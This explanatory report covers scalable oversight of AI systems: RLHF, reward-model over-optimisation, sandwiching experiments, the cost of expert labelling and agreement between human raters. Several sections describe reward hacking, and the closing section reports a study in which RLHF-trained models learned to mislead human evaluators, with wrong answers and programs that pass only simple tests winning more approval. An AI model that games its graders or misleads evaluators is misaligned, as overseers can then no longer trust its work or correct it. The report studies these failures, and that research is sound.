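# Scalable oversight of AI systems: cost, consistency and high-stakes deployment

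## What is scalable oversight, and why does ordinary supervision run out?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably when human checking is scarce relative to the amount or difficulty of the work. It arises in training, where people's judgments steer what a system learns, and in deployment, where someone has to decide whether to accept the system's output. The standard way of training language models, which produce the text in chat assistants and coding agents, assumes that a person can read an output and tell whether it is good. This is true for many outputs, but the assumption fails when there are too many to read or when a person can't judge an output just by reading it.

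### How people supervise a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word on pages from the internet. A model with only this training will often continue a user's request instead of carrying it out. Developers usually correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A well-documented early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method.

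Hired labellers first wrote demonstrations, or good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The training set had 12,725 prompts, some sent to OpenAI by customers and others made up by the labellers.

Next came comparisons. For each of 33,207 prompts, a labeller saw between four and nine answers and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking is an economical thing to ask for: K answers in order contain K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one sitting yields between 6 and 36 pairwise judgments. From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts r until the formula

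P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

fits the labellers' choices as closely as possible. Only the difference in score matters. A gap of zero means a coin toss, and a gap of 2 means that the reward model puts the chance at about 88%.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The model answered prompts from a set of 31,144, the reward model scored each answer, and a training algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody labelled anything at this stage. To discourage training from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, the team subtracted a penalty that grew as the model drifted away from the answers it would have given after training on the demonstrations alone.

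About 40 contractors supplied all the judgments. OpenAI chose them partly by testing how closely their rankings and their flagging of sensitive text matched the researchers' own. Ouyang and colleagues kept the group small to allow "high-bandwidth communication": they amended confusing instructions during the project and answered questions in a shared chat room. The tasks also suited the labellers. Half the prompts in the comparison set had 64 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or a piece of one), the most common request was to write something, and an attentive non-specialist can rank four short stories about a frog without help. OpenAI generally told labellers to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked.

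Under these conditions, a small amount of supervision had a large effect. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

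These same conditions also limit the method. Each comparison was usually judged by a single labeller because of cost. Skipping the hard prompts kept out bad labels, but it left the model unsupervised on those prompts. Ouyang and colleagues thought it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supervise every task a model performs, and hoped that good behaviour would carry over to tasks nobody had checked. To some extent it did. InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. The team reported this from examples and did not measure it.

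### Too much to check, too hard to check

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) described the shortage of supervision before there were chat assistants to supervise, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot's owner wants a result that would still please someone who had inspected it closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The paper treats scalable oversight as the problem of using a limited "oversight budget" well, which means inspecting a few results closely, checking many more with the quick signals, and finding a way to learn when those signals are trustworthy.

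In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use the term differently, to mean supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of what a task requires. Unlike the office inspector, who lacks time, a supervisor in this situation may not know enough to recognise a good result even with a free week to check it.

Ordinary supervision runs out when there is too much work to check or when the work is too hard to check, and writers often don't distinguish the two. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation beside the complexity of what people have to evaluate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise groups agents that act faster than a person can review with agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise. Ye and Benton (2026) rightly separate the two problems in *Efficiently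 Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. For most tasks, we can tell which problem applies by asking whether a competent expert, unaided but with unlimited time, would reach a reliable verdict. If the expert would, the only problem is the amount of work; otherwise, the work is too hard to check.

Volume is the more pressing of the two problems at present, at least in software. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that it threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds expert understanding. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line, which is consistent with their argument but a rough measure, since a reviewer can read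 without commenting. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at one large software company. Developers who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty in keeping up with proposed changes. The survey cannot show that AI review is useless, because the teams with the worst backlogs may be the most likely to use it, but it does not support the hope that adding a second model will clear the backlog.

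Some work is too hard for people to check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds a less obvious class of tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how far a set of laboratory tests predicts an AI system's behaviour elsewhere. People do judge such questions, sometimes confidently, but if their errors lean in the same direction, asking more people will not average them out.

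The boundary between the two cases depends on the reviewer and the size of the job. Given enough time, an expert may be able to judge each function in a million lines of code, but not the program as a whole. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. When experts could judge the work, the aim is to make each hour of their time cover more outputs. Extra hours help little if the work is beyond their judgement. Either the supervisor then needs help judging it, for instance from debate, in which two models argue opposing answers before a judge, or the training has to produce good behaviour beyond what the supervisor can verify. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols like debate in production.

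### Over-optimisation

Either shortage pushes developers towards a substitute for human judgment, and substitutes have a characteristic way of failing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives another hypothetical example, in which a robot is rewarded for using bleach because using more bleach ordinarily gets an office cleaner. The robot cleans more at first, but later it pours bleach down the drain. Bleach use was a fair measure of cleaning until the robot began to optimise for it, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law.

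A reward model is an imperfect measure of answer quality. It scores most ordinary answers correctly, but training searches for the answers it scores highest, including those it scores highly by mistake. Over-optimisation happens when further training raises the reward while the true quality of the answers falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it. Human labels in the quantity they needed would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers optimised against the proxies while recording the gold score. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. For the simplest method, which draws many answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, it followed the curve

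R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the distance between the selected answers and the model's original behaviour, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.1, true quality has risen by 2.5 when d reaches 5, and the whole gain is gone by d = 10.

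Reward models trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A penalty for drift, like the one in InstructGPT, had much the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that extra labels bring quickly diminishing returns. The best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers permit. The same mathematics describes picking the best from many random draws, where the best of a thousand is only a little better than the best of a hundred. Taken at face value, √log M implies that going from 600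 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by only about 40%. The paper's experiments covered that range, again with a model in place of the raters, and the results fitted the curve closely. For the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the fact that returns diminish fast. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks doing harm.

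In practice nobody has a gold score to monitor, because each measurement of true quality takes expert time. Ye and Benton trained models to write short stories and research plans, and saw quality by the expert's standard rise and then fall within a few hundred training steps. They found the damage difficult to reverse.

### Testing a method when nobody knows the answer

Gao and colleagues could plot the fall only because they had built the standard they measured against. Someone supervising work that is too hard to check has no such standard, so they may be unable to tell an oversight method that fails from one that succeeds. Sandwiching is a way to test methods while experts can still check the work. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than a second group, the experts. The less capable group supervises the model, and the experts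 take no part until the end, when they assess the result.

Bowman and colleagues illustrate the design with medical advice. People with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that stay consistent. Once they are satisfied, clinicians evaluate the model's advice and compare it with that of a model that clinicians have supervised carefully. The researchers then revise the method and repeat the exercise. If the clinicians helped during the exercise, the experiment would measure the value of expert help, which won't be available when the method is needed. The goal is a method that non-experts can apply correctly the first time, on many kinds of task, without anyone checking their work.

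Their first experiment was a reduced version, in which existing answer keys replaced the experts and participants could only chat with the model. One task used exam questions, many of them specialised. The other used questions about a story of some 5,000 words, with five minutes to answer. Participants using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Each task had only five participants, one of whom outperformed the model unaided (with 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). The researchers left both of these people out of the results.

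The design also suits cases where there is too much work to check. Ye and Benton use a strong model to stand in for an expert with limited time, train a weaker model, and count how many times they consult the expert. Applying the result of any such experiment to systems that no expert can judge is an extrapolation.

To compare methods, Burns and colleagues introduced a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR):

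PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

In their experiments, the baseline is the weak supervisor's score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. If the baseline is 60, the ceiling is 80 and a new method scores 64.6, the method has recovered 4.6 of a possible 20 points, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. A PGR of 0 means no gain over the baseline, and 1 means the method matched the ceiling. These scores are invented, but two researchers did reach a PGR of 0.23 after seven days in Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* project, and AI agents later raised it to 0.97.

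When the baseline and ceiling are only two points apart, a one-point measurement error in the method's score changes the PGR by 0.5. The baseline and ceiling also vary between studies. Ye and Benton set their ceiling by training directly on the expert's scores, so a PGR of 0.8 in their work doesn't mean the same thing as a PGR of 0.8 in the work of Burns and colleagues.

A high PGR is not enough to make a method fit for use. The method also has to be affordable at the volume at which AI systems now work, including the expert time spent checking for over-optimisation. It has to be consistent, too. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and where most comparisons have one labeller, some of what the model learns depends on who that labeller was. Finally, it has to be safe to rely on when errors are serious, which an average score can't establish. Bowkis and colleagues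 point out that training for human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A method that judges 97 outputs in 100 correctly may be excellent for ranking short stories, but using it to approve changes to software that sets drug doses requires knowing what kind of errors it makes on the other three.

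## What does human supervision cost?

The cost of supervising a model with people depends on how long each judgment takes, what the rater's time costs, how many raters judge each output, how much work goes into checking the raters, and how often the developer needs new labels because the model has changed. These multiply:

cost = outputs × hours per judgment × hourly price × raters per output × (1 + q) × rounds

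Here q is the ratio of quality-control time to rating time, and a round is one collection of labels. Longer and more specialised tasks tend to raise every term except the number of outputs. If the hours, price, number of raters and number of rounds each double, the total cost is 16 times as large.

### The parts of the bill

A simple judgment can take about a minute. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of how well AI models advise laypeople on Chinese civil law, two reviewers with master's degrees in law each spent 15 hours judging whether each of 800 short consultations gave enough information.

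Professional work takes much longer to judge. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts from 44 occupations to compare deliverables such as spreadsheets and slide decks without telling them which came from an AI model. Comparisons took over an hour on average. The tasks take a professional about seven hours to complete, and some come with more than a dozen reference files. A grader who hasn't read those files can't tell whether the deliverable uses them correctly, so checking time depends on the reference material as well as on the length of the output.

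The graders in *GDPval* needed roughly a seventh of the time it takes to do the work, but checking doesn't always save that much time. Annotators for *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark for translating data-science code, spent about 20 minutes writing a small translation and another 15 verifying it. Whole projects took an hour and a half to write and an hour to verify, or two-thirds as long. Part of the difference is probably that someone comparing two reports can stop once one is clearly better, while someone verifying a translation has to confirm that all of it works.

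Researchers are also setting longer tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks to the *GDPval* collection. The new tasks take experts a median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for the older ones, and have a median of six reference files, compared with one. The team deliberately chose demanding work, so the gap reflects what researchers now want to test and may be weak evidence of how jobs are changing.

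Hourly pay varies even more than checking time. The legal reviewers for *LexPilot* earned $15 an hour, about twice the $7 that undergraduates received for drafting the consultations. *ORCA* paid $24 an hour to people with five to ten years' experience in data science. Recruiters in the United States advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Specialisation raises pay partly because fewer people can do the work. The *LexPilot* reviewers, for example, couldn't replace the civil rights attorneys, because a degree in Chinese law doesn't qualify anyone to assess an American civil rights claim.

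Advertised rates overstate what a typical contractor earns. Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to produce training data for AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or 80 minutes' work at $100 an hour. Most contractors must therefore work part-time or earn much less than the attorneys.

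The developer pays more than the contractor receives. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, according to a Chinese summary of reporting on the company's finances (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). At that ratio, the developer pays $150 for an hour that earns the expert $100.

Difficult judgments also need more than one rater. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests AI-written research reports against lists of required points. For twelve reports, two people independently labelled all 3,695 pairs of report and required point, and a third settled the disagreements, which took at least 7,390 human judgments in total. An AI judge cost about 27 cents a report. Patwardhan and colleagues took three outputs from each model for each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each output. At an hour each and an assumed $100 an hour, the resulting 1,980 comparisons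 cost about $200,000 per model, and each new model needs a new round of grading.

Quality control adds to the cost both before and after rating. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave labellers 30 test questions and admitted only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. They then mixed more test questions into the regular work and dropped labellers whose accuracy fell too far. They collected 1,085,590 labels and kept about 800,000, or about 136 collected for every 100 usable, after removing the test questions and the steps that labellers couldn't finish.

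In specialised fields, the reviewer usually costs more than the person whose work is being reviewed. For the benchmark *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a senior auditor reviewed every final piece of work by other licensed accountants, and the auditors spent a little over 1,100 hours in total.

### From comparisons to criteria

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) documents in detail how human data was collected for a general chat assistant. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers and recorded how much better it was. They made 1,418,091 of these comparisons, over forty times the number of ranked prompts used for InstructGPT. Meta had also paid people to write example answers, but stopped at 27,540. When the team examined 180 of them, it found that the model's own answers were often just as good, so it shifted annotation effort to comparisons.

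Lightman and colleagues asked for much finer judgments. Their labellers read solutions to mathematics problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, or nearly eleven per solution. This kind of labelling costs more as the reasoning gets longer. At first the labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions, so the team had them stop at the first mistake. The labellers could also see the correct final answer, which isn't available in most professional work.

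Few teams now buy step labels in such quantities. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls expert labelling of every step prohibitively expensive at scale and generates the labels with a model instead. *PRO-Step* (2026) also uses a model, and checks 50 of the labelled solutions by hand.

HealthBench (2025), a test of how models respond in conversations about health, has experts write criteria for grading answers. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). They wrote about 185 criteria each on average, and their total is far smaller than Meta's 1.4 million comparisons. But a criterion such as "advises the patient to seek emergency care" can apply to every later answer to the same question, while a comparison covers only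 two particular answers. *ClinConsensus* takes the same approach to Chinese clinical cases, with 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases. The experts define a good answer once, but another person or a model still has to check each answer against the criteria.

### Why labels go stale

A reward model learns from labelled answers that one version of a model wrote. Training changes that model's answers, so the reward model then has to score kinds of text for which it has no labels. Over-optimisation exploits the reward model's mistakes on this text. The old labels are still correct, but keeping them doesn't help because they describe answers that the trained model no longer gives.

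Meta collected human comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Before each new round of training, annotators compared answers from the latest versions of the model, because the reward model's accuracy could "quickly degrade" without these new comparisons. The human work therefore continued throughout training.

Later labels may also be worth less than earlier ones. As Llama 2 improved, the two answers in a pair became harder to tell apart. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice in 80.7% of helpfulness pairs where they had rated one answer significantly better, but in only 54.7% where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure, which is not much better than chance. A close comparison costs at least as much to collect as an easy one and gives the reward model less to learn from. This effect adds to the diminishing returns that Aouad and colleagues found even with a fixed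 source of labels.

Lightman and colleagues avoided part of the problem by taking all their solutions from a single model that they didn't train further. They retrained the reward model between ten rounds of collection, each time showing labellers the wrong solutions it rated most highly. PRM800K therefore largely records the convincing mistakes of one model from 2023, and a newer model will make different ones.

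Criteria should last longer than comparisons because they are written for a question rather than for particular responses. They can still become outdated. Physicians who write them with today's errors in mind may leave out errors that only a later model makes, and a test stops being informative once all the leading models score about the same. Findeis (2026) concludes in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* that evaluation is never solved, since new models bring new blind spots.

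### A worked budget

Suppose a developer pays experts $100 an hour to grade 100,000 outputs. That rate is well above those in *LexPilot* and *ORCA* but below the highest rates in American advertisements. At 20 minutes per output, the work takes 33,333 hours and costs about $3.3 million. Using three raters per output raises the cost to $10 million. The table extends the calculation to outputs that take longer to check, counting eight hours as a working day.

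| Time to check one output | Cost, one rater | Cost, three raters | Working days of expert time, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $3.3 million | $10 million | 4,167 |
| 1 hour | $10 million | $30 million | 12,500 |
| 8 hours | $80 million | $240 million | 100,000 |

These figures leave out quality control and the supplier's share. With three raters, a margin like Mercor's and the proportion of unusable labels in PRM800K, the 20-minute dataset costs about $20 million. If each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons had taken one expert 20 minutes at $100 an hour, they would have cost about $47 million in wages.

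The dataset goes stale, so the total is a recurring cost. Replacing the dataset every month, with one rater per output, costs $40 million a year if each output takes 20 minutes to check and $960 million if each takes a day.

Few developers would collect that many day-long checks. They would grade fewer outputs, leaving the reward model less data to learn from. If each output takes a day to check, $3.3 million buys about 4,200 judgments. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The 4,200 judgments exceed that threshold, but it comes from short answers and may not apply to long professional work.

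### What laboratories spend

The market for human data is growing quickly. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that money came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like chat assistants. These figures come from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025.

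The figures for Mercor are reasonably consistent. Paying contractors $4 million a day is about $1.5 billion a year. If that is two-thirds of revenue, annual revenue is about $2.2 billion, which is between Sacra's estimates for June and October.

It is less certain how much any one laboratory spends. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a Time magazine figure of roughly $1 billion a year for each major developer. This is close to the cost of the monthly day-long checks in the example above, but it also has to cover everything else the developer pays people to write or grade. OpenAI's internal forecasts were lower, at $500 million a year for acquiring training data, falling to $200 million late in the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The forecast doesn't separate human labelling from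 other data, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

According to 茄子, Mercor also expects to depend less on foundation-model companies, projecting that they will supply under a third of its revenue by 2030. This isn't strong evidence that laboratories will need fewer experts, because their share could fall even while their spending rises, if revenue from other customers grows faster.

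### Money, people and time

For short tasks that many people can judge, human supervision is limited mainly by money. Companies can quickly hire and dismiss large numbers of generalists. A writer interviewed for 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article about people who train AI models, joined several hundred others writing prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria for Mercor. Each task took hours and then went to further reviewers. The project stopped two days after she started. Nobody had told her whose model the work was for, whereas InstructGPT's labellers could question the researchers directly. A company with a larger budget can hire more raters, but they may not understand what the developer wants.

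In specialised work, a project can run out of qualified people before it runs out of money. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of expert-level tasks for testing models, required contributors to have at least three years of practical experience and then pass an examination and a trial annotation. The experts in *GDPval* had 14 years' experience on average. The 262 physicians who worked on HealthBench would need about a year and a half of full-time work to complete the day-long checks in the table once. Higher pay can draw more doctors away from their patients, but new doctors can't be trained in time for the next round of labels.

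Delay becomes the tightest constraint when each check takes a long time and training can't continue without the result. Hiring more experts shortens the queue but does little to reduce the time one expert needs to check one output. A check that takes a day adds at least a day to every round. Rater fatigue adds further delay. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) limited annotators to six hours a day on a task that took 30 to 40 minutes per item. Compared with an eight-hour day, a limit like this lengthens the schedule by a third without changing the wage bill. In deployment, the person who needs the output has to wait for the check, for example when an agent finishes in minutes but its reviewer needs until the next day.

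All these calculations assume that an expert who spends the time will reach a reliable verdict. If no person can judge the work unaided, the formula still gives a price, but the developer may be paying for wrong labels.

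## How much do human raters agree, and what happens when they do not?

Without an answer key, the usual way to check labels is to have a second person judge the same outputs. If two qualified people often disagree, either some of the labels are wrong or the question has no single answer.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. It makes raters look better than they are, because some verdicts match by luck. Two people who toss coins to choose between answers A and B will match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

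κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, p_e is 0.5 if either answer was equally likely to win, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46.

Raters agree by chance more often when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two raters who each approve 90% of outputs at random will match on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), with a kappa of zero. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to mark answers from five language models. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. Agreement was highest, at 89%, for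 a small model that got only about one question in seven right. Yet its kappa was 0.62, slightly lower than the 0.66 for a larger model on which they agreed only 83% of the time.

### What experts agree on

Experts agree almost perfectly about some questions and poorly about others. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, three raters judged whether outputs met a set of criteria, and pairs of raters agreed 99.8% of the time. The researchers had kept only criteria about facts, quantities and structure, so this is close to the best human raters can do.

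Overall quality is harder to agree on. In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, professionals who compared whole deliverables agreed 71% of the time. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), expert graders wrote their own marking criteria before scoring, and only 46.7% of pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other. Agreement can also vary between questions about the same text. Two experts who rated emotional-support replies for *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had a kappa of 0.80 on soothing the user, 0.69 on reframing the problem and 0.40 on endorsing the user's view. The two experts had only 60 replies in common, so the last figure is very uncertain.

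*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians who graded answers for HealthBench agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time. Its own analysis covers 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether an answer met a written criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because 77% of all the judgments were passes, and two people passing answers at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement is a little under 0.4.

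Disagreement on this scale is normal in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline condition. In trials of a psychiatric manual, clinicians' agreement on major depression had a kappa of 0.28. An AI developer who hires doctors as raters should expect similar disagreement about borderline answers.

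### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from tired or hurried raters making careless mistakes that have little to do with the output. Researchers can expose this with test questions like those in PRM800K, or with control items that every rater judges. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) had six medical experts each judge a set of 200 answers with 15 control items, and removed one expert whose verdicts on the controls differed from the others'. *VeriTrail* (2025), which presents a method for detecting unsupported claims, spread its labelling over five days to limit fatigue. Removing unusual raters may not reduce disagreement much, though. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the votes of seven outlying physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

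Unclear instructions need a different remedy, because even careful raters will interpret them differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. Missing information has a similar effect. In HealthBench, graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases from conversations that physicians had separately tagged as lacking context or ambiguously phrased. They disagreed on only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, and on 13.2% where nothing was. The developer can supply the missing facts, define the criteria and give borderline examples. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI raters also benefit from written criteria. Two related models that graded the severity of omissions without a rubric reached a kappa of only 0.18. Better instructions have limits, since the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in HealthBench disagreement.

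Raters may also differ in expertise. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023) found that crowd workers agreed with one another about 56% of the time and trained annotators 79%. Training raters and sending difficult cases to specialists both help. Raters also need to be able to abstain. Philipp and colleagues let physicians abstain when they lacked the knowledge to judge, and the median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. If the physicians had been required to give a verdict, many of those abstentions would have been guesses.

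Finally, raters may want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of comparisons between chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these disputes and recorded the causes, often more than one per dispute. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while factual or other errors were a factor in 14% and 24%. The exact shares are uncertain because the three researchers who labelled the causes independently agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.59).

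Taking more care would not tell raters whether a user wants 50 words or 350. A developer could instruct raters to prefer short answers, which would raise agreement without changing what users want. When raters disagree about taste or values, it makes more sense to keep their individual votes, let users choose, or have the model ask users what they want.

### What voting buys

Taking a majority vote helps when raters make independent mistakes. If each of three raters is right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

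0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The table gives the same calculation for other levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Five raters cost five times as much as one, and if each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is 14 percentage points more accurate than a single rater. A developer can get the full benefit of three raters for less by calling the third only when the first two disagree, because the third vote can't change the result when they agree. Raters who are right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of outputs, so this method uses an average of 2.42 raters per output. Philipp and colleagues did something similar for most of their questions. The first two physicians produced no majority on 2,770 answers, and an additional physician's vote settled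 2,537 of them.

Majority voting doesn't correct errors that all raters share. Suppose that every rater misjudges the same one output in five and is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote of three is right only 77% of the time, a vote of five 79%, and no number of raters can exceed 80%. Two raters agree 83% of the time, compared with 58% if their errors were independent, because they always agree on the outputs that everyone misjudges. A developer who looked only at agreement would conclude that these raters were better. Raters can also lose their independence this way if they see the same AI recommendation before they decide.

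Nobody can work out how accurate InstructGPT's labellers were from their 73% agreement rate. Each would have been right about 84% of the time if every comparison had a right answer and the labellers made independent mistakes at the same rate, but neither assumption is safe for chatbot answers.

### What a reward model learns from disagreement

If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, InstructGPT's reward formula fits best when A scores ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher than B. If 90% do, the gap is 2.2. A reward model can therefore represent how the raters split, but not whether the dissenters were careless or wanted something else.

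Developers often remove even this information by training on the majority verdict alone, so a three-to-two vote counts the same as five to nothing. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on HelpSteer2, where raters score answers from 1 to 5. It scored two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. The gap was 0.86 for pairs that most raters considered a tie. Training on every individual vote did not solve the problem. The researchers' reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at identifying the pairs that divide people.

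Random mistakes by raters mainly increase the number of labels a developer needs. If raters accidentally reverse one label in five, an answer that 80% of people prefer will get only 68% of recorded votes. It still wins, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18. Measuring the smaller lead equally well takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, where e is the share of reversed labels. For e = 0.2, that is 2.8 times as many.

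Extra labels don't correct a systematic bias. Findeis lists length, position on the screen and style among the hidden biases in feedback on AI models. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60% of the time. With more data, the reward model's scores converge on a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favor of the wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning then amplifies the difference. If training penalises drift from the model's original behaviour with weight λ, full optimisation multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(Δr/λ), where Δr is the difference in score. With λ = 0.1, that factor is about 58, so a modest preference among raters can lead a model that originally gave the confident wrong answer half the time to give it 98% of the time. The same amplification applies to preferences that the developer wants to keep, which is partly why RLHF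 works so well.

### Training against people who can be fooled

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. They had people judge a model's work on tasks with known answers, both before and after the model was trained with RLHF.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments and another with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. During training, the researchers rewarded the model when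 its program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced each output.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
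| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

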